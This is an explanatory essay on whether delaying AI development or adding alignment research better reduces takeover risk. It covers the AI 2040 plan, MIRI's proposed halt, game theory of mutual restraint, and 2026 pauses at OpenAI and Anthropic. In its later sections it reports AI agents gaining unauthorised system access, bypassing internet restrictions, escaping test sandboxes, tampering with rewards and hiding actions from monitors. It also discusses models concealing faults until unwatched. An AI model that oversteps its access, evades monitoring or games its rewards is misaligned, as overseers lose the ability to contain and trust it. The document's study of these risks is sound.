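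The other lettered plans in AI 2040 differ from Greenblatt's 2025 plans. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, Plan B is to sabotage China, Plan C is to use some of the lead to work on safety, and Plan D is to race at full speed. There is also a Plan S, which is to halt indefinitely.

In Plan A, developers keep advancing AI beyond its 2029 level within a rising limit on capability, then pause in the mid-2030s, when their systems are better than top human experts. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the plan pauses at this level. Such systems could do most of the alignment research, and people could probably still contain them in secure data centres if they turned out to be misaligned, but nobody could count on containing a superintelligence.

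Alignment research fills the pause. In the interview, Kokotajlo describes four stages:

1. Developers build strong controls, with separately trained AI systems monitoring one another and adversarial teams looking for weaknesses.
2. They use better data, new training methods and studies of the models' internals to create honest, cooperative systems at the level of top experts.
3. They put vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment.
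4. With that workforce, they develop AI whose safety people can understand much better, or even prove.

If the problem is still unsolved at the end, the pause can continue.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why three months would not be enough. A misaligned system may hide its faults until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on quick tests to find every mistake. There may be several new types of AI between today's models and superintelligence, and developers may have to stop and repeat a training run for each. Safety measures can also slow training.

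His answers nearly separate the effect of time from the effect of effort. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only people did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve the problem in a few years. So he values the decade mainly because it lets people create such researchers and gives those researchers time to work. He would value it much less if developers had to shut down their best systems during that time.

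In a comment under the announcement *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the plan's authors adds that many people would have years of access to AI systems at roughly human level, and could use them to work on questions that are more philosophical than technical. The author concedes that it may be very hard to make AI systems good at such questions.

Alexander gives four reasons not to plan for a much longer delay. The agreement might collapse, or a hidden project might catch up. Better chips and methods would eventually let small groups train dangerous systems. Wars, pandemics and other threats would continue in the meantime. He thinks these reasons justify a delay of a decade or two, rather than a century. He expects the pause to do less harm than a freeze would, because expert-level AI would already be curing diseases during it.

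### Objections to the plan

In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collects criticisms and answers many of them. Several of the criticisms bear on how much ten years would be worth.

Mitchell Porter, a commenter, doesn't believe people can hold AI at expert level for years. He expects millions of brilliant AI systems to produce superintelligence or escape control long before 2040, no matter how strict the rules are. One of the plan's authors replied that a secret project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. The authors estimate about a 10% chance that such a project reaches the plan's expert level undetected before 2040.

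They think the deal itself is in more danger, with about a 50% chance that it dissolves or seriously weakens by then. If the chance of it ending is the same each year while it is in force, a planned ten-year delay lasts about seven years on average.

Tom Davidson and others worry about an overhang, which is unused computing power or ideas that pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump after it. Kokotajlo agrees that a collapse of the deal could leave developers with ten or even 100 times more computing power than they started with. They would then pass through the most dangerous period faster than if there had been no deal. The plan is to destroy the newer data centres if the deal fails. This might work, but the value of the ten years would then depend on governments taking a drastic step during a crisis.

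A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* raised the same worry about Plan S, objecting that it would let chip production keep growing during the halt. After several decades, the commenter argued, AI could advance so much faster that the halt would have done more harm than good. The commenter would instead reduce the number of chips and ban research into better ones.

Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before publication, called it selectively optimistic. He finds it hard to tell which events readers should aim for and which the authors included because they seemed realistic. That makes the plan harder to use as evidence about delay, because a good ending might come from the extra time or from the long series of wise decisions the authors have the US government make.

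### People who expect little from one lever

Some critics see almost no value in delay because they don't expect the danger. According to Mowshowitz, Ramez Naam calls superintelligence "a made up threat" and describes controls on computing power as authoritarian. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the main disagreement is over how capable AI will become. Mowshowitz agrees with Buterin that Plan A would be a serious mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

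This view also lowers the value of alignment research for preventing takeover. If takeover risk is only 0.5%, neither delay nor research can reduce it by more than 0.5 percentage points. Research could still be the better choice for someone who holds this view, because it also makes ordinary AI products more reliable, while a long delay postpones them.

Other people expect very little from the alignment research that most of the field does. The critic of the 50%-to-5% estimate would rather learn how to build a limited AGI in a way people properly understand, and doubts that large amounts of ordinary research would contribute much of what is needed. Anyone who agrees, or who shares Soares's view that alignment depends on serial theoretical work, would expect adding fifty engineers just before a dangerous deployment to achieve almost nothing.

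Porter's objection instead implies that if AI systems at expert level are already uncontrollable, a pause at that level is worthless, but a halt well below it could still be valuable. People who agree that the risk is very high can therefore still disagree sharply about when to stop.

These critics mostly argue without giving probabilities, so their views are hard to compare with Greenblatt's. Published percentages come mainly from people who think both time and research help. An average of those percentages would leave out many people who think one of the two is useless.

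### How much weight the numbers can bear

The estimates are most useful as evidence of how well-informed people rank the options. When the same person judges two scenarios, some of their general optimism or pessimism cancels out in the comparison. A reader who thinks Greenblatt's 7% and 75% are both far too high can still learn that, in his judgment, a better response to AI risk could remove most of the risk.

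Greenblatt has earned some credibility as a forecaster. Mowshowitz notes that he had the second most accurate AI forecasts of 2025 out of 413 entries. But forecasters can check a year's predictions about AI progress against many results, and they have no such results for takeover. If takeover never happens, nobody will learn whether the risk was 7% or 40%. Nor can anyone measure the effect of a slowdown by comparing the same decade with and without it.

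The estimates also differ in what they count. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if his team's Plan A happens, about twice Greenblatt's 7% for takeover in a similar scenario. Catastrophe may include outcomes besides takeover, or the two co-authors may disagree. The 15% may also cover cases in which the deal collapses. If it does, and if the deal collapses half the time and the risk is 7% when it holds, then the risk after a collapse is only 23%. That would be surprisingly low, since Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not in a race.

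Agreement between these forecasters is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters, because they write together and read each other's drafts. Their estimates can also change quickly. Soon after the plan came out, an interviewer on a podcast from Lawfare, which covers law and national security, asked Kokotajlo why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

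A three-month pause or a team of fifty engineers might change the risk by one or two percentage points. That is smaller than the eight-point gap between Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's figures, and none of the scenarios describes a change that small. A useful estimate would require asking forecasters about choices of that size, such as three more months with the same staff or fifty more engineers with the same deadline. The answers would still be guesses, but each would be about the effect of time alone or staff alone.

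## Can delay be obtained, and what did the pauses of 2026 buy?

A three-month delay matters only if someone can bring it about. A company can stop its own training run without asking anyone, but the delay ends when a rival catches up. Laws and treaties can last longer if governments want them and can check who is obeying.

### How long each route lasts

Carlsmith describes two ways a single developer can hold back. It can use up its lead on safety work, or drop out of the race and let others pass. A developer that drops out has more staff and computing power for safety research, and can publish the results for everyone, but the companies still racing create much the same danger as before.

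Estimates of the gaps between top companies are rough. In Greenblatt's scenario for a responsible leader, the company has two to nine months of lead time it can use. Larsen and colleagues guessed in 2022 that the more careful companies were over six months ahead of the less careful ones. Outsiders can't easily check these figures because a company's real lead depends on models it has not released.

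Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours an international halt.

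| Who holds back | How long before others catch up | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company | Months at most | A decision by its leaders |
| The United States | About six months | A national law |
| The United States and China | A couple of years | An agreement that each can verify |
| Nearly every country | Years, perhaps decades | Worldwide monitoring and enforcement |

Carlsmith is more hopeful about national law than about treaties, though he is fairly pessimistic about both. He would require a company to submit a safety case to a neutral regulator before each dangerous step, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. The regulator could examine the company's secrets without passing them to competitors, so the companies could keep competing.

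Rival countries would find that arrangement much harder to trust. An American developer would have to reveal its methods to an international body whose staff might leak them to China, where a hidden project could use them. The countries could agree to share everything, but then the leader would lose its advantage. They could also forbid all further development and leave approvals for later, but then they would have no agreed way to end the halt. Carlsmith suggests that more neutral evaluators or AI-assisted checking might help, but says he doesn't know of a full solution.

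A treaty also has to cope with better training methods. Governments can find large data centres and track advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. It is much harder to find a small team that is working out how to train the same model with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If a secret project has a share s of the leader's computing power and the leader stands still, then

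time to catch up = halving time × log₂(1/s)

| Secret project's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the leader's | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% of the leader's | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because researchers need computing power to test new methods, though AI systems that do research could speed it up. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every eight months, the secret project in the AI 2040 plan, with a thirtieth of the leaders' computing power, would match the pre-deal frontier in a little over three years, well before the planned decade ended.

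Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophic AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, especially if it lowered the limit on computing power over time. He doubts it could do so for several decades. To be confident that nobody anywhere was improving training methods, the coalition would need surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

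### When two rivals can both hold back

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that this can be wrong when the race might kill everyone, and gives an example with two countries:

- If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. Otherwise, your country shapes the world that follows.
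- If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes the world.
- If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10%, and the world that follows is somewhere between the two.

If the rival is going to rush, you have good reason to rush too, because getting there first lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and gives you the future you prefer. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth the added risk.

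The answer depends on how much you dislike a world the rival shapes. In this example, extinction is worth 0 to you, a world shaped by the rival 0.5, a shared world 0.75, and a world shaped by your own country 1. If both countries rush, each is assumed equally likely to finish first. Your expected outcomes are then as follows.

| | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.68 | 0.20 |
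| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The best choice is to do whatever the rival does. If the rival sees its own choice the same way, mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by breaking it. A race is also stable because neither side gains by stopping alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do as well as on its own preferences. With these values, a side does better to hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. If it values the rival's world at only 0.2 and a shared one at 0.6, it needs to be 84% sure. Inspections can provide some of that confidence. Officials who announce that the other side will never cooperate undermine it, and may cause the race they predict.

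Mutual restraint can break down for several reasons:

- One side hates the prospect of the other's success too much. If you value a world the rival shapes at less than about 0.11, you should rush even when you are certain that the rival will not. A shared world is then not good enough to make up for giving up the chance of your own.
- One side doesn't believe in the danger. A government that puts the risk from its own project at 5% expects 0.95 from rushing alone, which is more than even a perfectly safe shared world is worth to it. It would not want an agreement at all.
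- Waiting doesn't make AI much safer. At the original values, holding back together is only better than rushing alone if it brings the risk of extinction below 33%. An agreement that gains years but produces little alignment research would give both sides a reason to leave.
- There are more than two countries. If you have four rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the result by rushing, each must be about 82% likely to hold back to give you the 46% you need.

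Cooperation can also be easier than in a stag hunt. Two hurried projects may be more dangerous than one, because either could go wrong. If the risk of extinction is 80% when both rush, a project whose rival rushes gets only 0.15 from rushing too, compared with 0.20 from holding back. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

All these probabilities are invented, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that the real incentives favour slowing down without enforcement. He also warns that leaders may hold false beliefs or act irrationally. But the example shows that a race isn't inevitable just because each country wants to win. American and Chinese leaders who feared extinction and could watch each other's data centres might both prefer to wait.

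### The case for an international halt

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want the two countries to go much further than a short delay. They believe that nobody knows how to align superintelligence and that developers are not on course to find out in time. They consider even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable, because governments strictly regulate nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

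In their proposed agreement, the United States and China lead a coalition that stops AI capabilities from advancing until developers can proceed safely, which might take decades. The main rules concern how much computation a developer may use to train a model:

- The agreement bans training above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
- Developers need approval, and accept monitoring, for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.
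- Smaller training runs remain free.

The agreement's upper limit on computation is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. Developers could still run existing models, so alignment researchers would keep much of the AI labour they already have. But the agreement would also ban some research into better training methods, and governments would have to decide which alignment experiments the ban covered.

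To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors access to data centres. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Officials would also use electricity data, intelligence work and whistleblowers to look for hidden data centres.

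The authors concede that the agreement would postpone useful technology, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets during inspections and impose costs on industry. They also see some danger of authoritarian abuse, though less than on the present course. They think the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but that the political will does not yet exist.

An earlier MIRI research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compares a halt with three alternatives. In the first, the US government races for control of advanced AI through a national project. In the second, a light-touch policy lets companies continue much as they do now. In the third, called sabotage, countries slow one another by threatening to damage rival projects. MIRI rates four dangers in each case.

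| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch policy | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are MIRI's own judgments, and MIRI made them assuming that the halt works. That assumption is the most doubtful part, and the agenda lists "difficult to implement" among the halt's drawbacks. If one large country secretly broke the halt, the risks of loss of control and war might both be higher than MIRI rated them.

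The more persuasive part of MIRI's case is for preparing to stop. MIRI calls the necessary laws, institutions and monitoring equipment an "Off Switch", and points out in its agenda that people who disagree about when to halt could still agree to build one. Carlsmith likewise supports "building the brakes". An off switch would be useful whether someone expects to need three months or 30 years.

Scher and colleagues differ from Carlsmith over when a halt should end. They cite a public statement from late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatures, that calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety. Carlsmith thinks such high absolute standards could be a mistake, and would instead compare the gains and losses of each further year of delay.

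The plan also gets harder to carry out as time passes. The agreement aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, but by the autumn of 2026 METR already attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips will spread and the harder monitoring will become.

### Ways that delay could backfire

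Delay can make AI safer, but it could also make it more dangerous by creating an overhang. If training methods keep improving during a two-year pause, and the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, developers could get eight times as much from the same chips when the pause ends. People would face several years of progress at once, with little chance to adapt.

Carlsmith prefers lasting rules to a single pause followed by unrestricted development. The rules would apply at each new level of capability and let developers move on when they meet the safety standard, so progress would arrive in steps. This deals with an overhang as long as the rules stay in force.

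A pause can also let rivals catch up, including authoritarian governments that could use AI to dominate others. Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Although an agreement could in principle freeze every country in its current position, a leader that stops building gives followers time to steal or rediscover its methods, and it may have to share secrets to get new systems approved. Losing a six-month lead matters much less if the leader would probably have lost control of what it built than if it could have used the time to build safe AI.

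Carlsmith worries most that restraint will concentrate power. To enforce a worldwide limit, countries might merge their AI projects into one, or let a single country use military superiority to stop the others. Whoever ran the surviving project could become extremely powerful.

Not every kind of delay concentrates power. A company that uses up its lead by slowing down gives nobody else new powers, and a regulator can restrict a technology without owning it, as aviation regulators do when they ground aircraft. Carlsmith notes that an unrestrained race may also concentrate power in a company or government. An agreement could divide oversight among several bodies, require openness and expire unless the members renew it. These safeguards are sensible, but no institution has applied them to anything as valuable as superintelligence, so the objection is fair when applied to the most ambitious plans.

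Political backlash is more likely to affect small delays. If a government imposes a badly designed slowdown, or one based on a warning that proves false, it may turn voters and companies against later measures without making anyone safer. Advocates can reduce this risk by asking for limits tied to evidence, such as a failed safety test, and by preparing the rules beforehand. They cannot remove it, because a successful precaution often looks unnecessary afterwards.

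Many critics think that work on restraint will achieve nothing. Carlsmith replies that political will can change quickly once AI starts to transform people's lives, and that a low chance of success can still justify the effort. The same is true of many alignment projects. He rejects the view that people should abandon technical work to pursue a ban, because he sees realistic futures, with and without a long pause, in which technical work is decisive.

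### The pauses at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed parts of its development without any law or treaty requiring it to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The company's AI agents had gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems during testing in July, and there was early evidence about Astra's hacking capabilities.

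OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It restored limited access fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. The company also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI used the two weeks to better isolate its research systems, look for weaknesses in them and monitor more of its models' activity.

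OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and meanwhile used smaller training runs to study how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not announce a matching pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Both companies were preparing to go public, so each had a strong commercial reason not to fall behind.

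OpenAI paused again in September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that bypassed the company's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. This pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. It ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

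OpenAI spent those days testing its defences. Teams of AI agents tried to escape from restricted research systems, and found software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape. The company fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also reported the flaws to the makers of the software, some of which other companies use.

Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving a release keeps the model from customers, but it slows the development of a more capable successor only if the company also stops using the shelved model for that work.

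### Anthropic's pauses and reassigned staff

Anthropic made its largest changes before the summer's incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates them to April, when the security team judged that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-equipped thieves, and staff were using many more autonomous agents.

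The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before its members could return to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

This was more a reassignment of staff than a delay, and it shows that a developer can redirect a large group quickly. But the engineers moved to security, where their existing skills were probably more useful, so we can infer little from this about how much they would have achieved in alignment research.

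Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments, the simulated tasks on which its models train. Staff had been creating them faster than reviewers could check them, and some of the environments rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, the company rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It reinstated those only after fixing them.

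On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in tests run by an outside organisation. It paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own evaluations, and suspended training in higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes the company as saying it needed time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test systems. By 31 August, the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting review.

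Anthropic's earlier statement that it did not need to pause therefore contrasted less with OpenAI's approach than it first seemed to. Both companies stopped the activities they thought most dangerous and continued others.

| Company | What it stopped | Trigger | Length | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to RL environments | Faulty environments were outpacing review | About a month from April | Finding and fixing environments that rewarded cheating |
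| OpenAI | RL for its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident and concerns about Astra | Two weeks | Isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety requirements and smaller tests |
| Anthropic | Hacking evaluations of unreleased models | Unauthorised access by Claude models | Over by 31 August | Stronger isolation, with automatic blocking |
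| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | The same | Several weeks, longer for some | Monitoring and review |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days | Searching for escape routes and closing them |

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies. The technology site tbreak reports that Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, dismissed OpenAI's August announcement as "safety by press release". She also questioned whether measures that companies choose for themselves can be effective if no government supervises them. The same article quotes Mowshowitz as "very happy to see this", though he added that the details and follow-through would matter.

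Outside evaluators have examined part of OpenAI's work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

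### How much longer would they wait?

The companies have been more willing to pause for weeks than to commit to pausing in advance. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The earlier policy had always allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

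The change resembles a stag hunt. A company that expects its rivals to race has little reason to promise to stop, and once it withdraws its promise, its rivals have less reason to make one. Anthropic still paused some training that summer without a formal commitment, but outsiders can no longer predict when it will pause.

By August, many people in the industry were asking for coordination instead. Axios reports that all the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic says only that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed. The company itself supports having a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "an extra year or two" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

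A delay of one to two years would be 15 to 30 times as long as OpenAI's two training pauses, which totaled 25 days. A company that paused alone for a year would probably lose its lead and fall behind, so calls for a year-long pause make sense only if rivals stop too. A company gives up little in the meantime by signing such a call. An agreement among several companies to let the same inspectors check their training runs, or to name the test results that would make them all stop, would be stronger evidence of willingness.

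The US government has not required any of this. OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra, and the federal review of new models is also voluntary, though its details are unpublished. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. A law that binds every American developer is the most promising route to a longer domestic delay, but that route is closed as long as this remains the policy. A frightening accident or a change of leadership could reopen it.

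Pressure can also come from employees. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. The company had already lost its heads of ethics and safety systems, among others. Researchers are hard to replace, so a company may prefer losing two weeks of training to losing several of them. But staff probably have more influence just after an incident than when a danger is still theoretical.

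### Where the time went

The companies spent most of these pauses on security and containment. OpenAI isolated its research systems, monitored its models and searched for ways agents could escape. Anthropic did much the same in August. Its 150 engineers had worked on security, reliability and privacy.

Some alignment work took place alongside this. OpenAI applied its alignment methods at more stages of training and prioritised safety and alignment projects when it moved work to the more secure systems. It also reported that Astra behaved much better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test with the hardest hacking tasks, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes Astra's alignment to several long-running projects, so the improvement is better evidence for sustained research than for a two-week pause.

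Anthropic's clearest alignment result came from an experiment on the causes of misbehaviour, in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test system, attacked other organisations and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree, and the company concluded that its earlier work on faulty environments was a major reason. If so, the April freeze did more for alignment than the August pauses, though it attracted far less attention and Anthropic does not describe it as a halt to training.

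If alignment researchers everywhere had gained the 25 days at OpenAI, the benefit in a 12-month window at λ = 0.5 would have equaled that of 14% more research effort throughout the year. The real gain was surely smaller. Anthropic continued most of its training, so the next dangerous step may not have come any later. During the September pause, OpenAI's researchers also could not use their most capable models as agents, which made each day of delay less valuable.

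Security work still helps alignment researchers later. They can study a near-dangerous model only if the company can contain it, and a delay helps them far more if they can keep using their best models. A few weeks spent on better containment could therefore help their research during a longer pause, or even without one, and containment also lowers the risk directly.

One practical reason companies spend short pauses on security is that they can test whether a fix works. When an agent escapes from a test system, the escape is visible, and engineers can close the route and let other agents try again, as OpenAI did within 11 days. A team can also set a clear condition for resuming work, as Anthropic did for its reassigned staff. Companies have no comparable test to show that their next model has no hidden goals.

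Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. Freedman expected the length of future efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment. If alignment is hard to verify, a careful company needs a longer pause but faces market pressure for a shorter one, and it has no clear result to show investors who want to know when the pause will end.

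## Are delay and research complements or substitutes?

Some people reject the choice between delay and research because they think each makes the other more valuable. In economic terms, the two are complements if more of one raises the value of adding the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it.

The argument that they are complements combines two claims:

- Research helps people obtain a delay and end it well. It can produce evidence that a system is dangerous, which justifies slowing down, and standards for deciding when to go on.
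- Research gives people something to accomplish in the extra time. A month in which nobody learns anything leaves the next system just as dangerous.

Either claim could be true without the other. A frightening test result might lead to a ten-year halt in which alignment research makes no progress. Or researchers might be ready to use a delay well but have no evidence that could persuade anyone to grant it.

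### Tying delay to evidence

Developers have tried to connect research to delay through if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives their general form: if a model has capability X, protective measures Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if it needs more time to implement them. He calls X a tripwire. His examples include the ability to guide a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon and the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.

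METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve. These policies are appealing because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is today can still agree on what they would do if a test showed a particular danger.

Karnofsky includes the cost of delay when he chooses tripwires. In principle, protective measures should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of holding back useful products. For example, a 2% chance of a catastrophe that does $100 billion of damage amounts to $2 billion of expected damage. A delay that halves that chance is worth up to $1 billion by this standard.

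Someone also has to develop a test for the tripwire. In 2024, most tests were much easier than the dangerous task, so a model that failed them was probably safe, but one that passed wasn't necessarily dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests "limit evals", the hardest tests that people could run in practice. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A model that passed might still be unable to cause real harm, but no practical test could show this. Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility of danger at that point and accept burdensome precautions.

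OpenAI applies similar reasoning on a much smaller scale. If its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A company that waited for proof of danger would carry on when the evidence was unclear.

### What would end a pause

A developer that has stopped at a tripwire needs a standard for starting again. It could present a safety case, the structured argument introduced earlier. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) require such a case to show that the probability of a catastrophe in a set period is below an agreed limit, such as 0.1%. They describe four types of argument a developer could use.

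| Argument | What the developer claims | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | It fails hard tests after training meant to bring out its full abilities |
| Control | The system could not cause one under the restrictions around it | Expert attackers cannot get past the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one but would not | Its good behaviour in tests will continue in real use |
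| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system safe | The advisers are honest and at least as reliable as human experts |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as their systems become more powerful. If so, research largely determines how long a pause has to last. Once a model can cause serious harm, the developer can no longer argue inability and has to wait until it can make one of the other arguments. The wait might be weeks if researchers have already tested good methods of control. It might be years if the developer must show that the model is not just pretending to be aligned until it has a chance to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think showing this will probably require fundamental advances.

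OpenAI now relies mainly on control during training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it uses strict isolation and trains its frontier models without live internet access. This may be one reason its pauses were short. The engineers had to show that they could contain the models, but not that the models were trustworthy. If a future system is too capable to contain, nobody can say how long a similar pause would need to last.

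OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process and acknowledged that its new requirements slowed its releases.

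*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), from a British centre for safety research, calls for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues warn that a safety case may leave out a danger without evaluators noticing, a weakness already known from safety cases in other industries. They recommend that outside experts write an opposing "risk case" so that evaluators hear both sides. They also want auditors to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the argument, so a later finding could restart the delay.

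### When a finding changed the plan

Most of the pauses of 2026 followed a mix of incidents and test results. Decisions that a finding prompted without an incident would help show whether research can cause a delay by itself.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called ASL-3, mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026), who helped METR develop the first responsible scaling policies and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. This finding led to more safety work, not a pause. Anthropic's researchers had prioritized better filters against dangerous requests largely because the policy required strong protection, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached the same level of protection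 without something like it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a decision that caused a short delay. Staff trying out a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests, improve the model's alignment on long tasks and add monitoring. It then restored limited access. Research gave OpenAI both a reason to pause and something to do during the pause, although the failures happened in real work and were partly accidents.

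OpenAI's decision to slow work on Astra in August looks most like an if-then commitment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's internal policy had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical threshold. Axios reported that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the decision came less than a month after it. OpenAI gave both the break-in and its finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the finding alone would have been enough.

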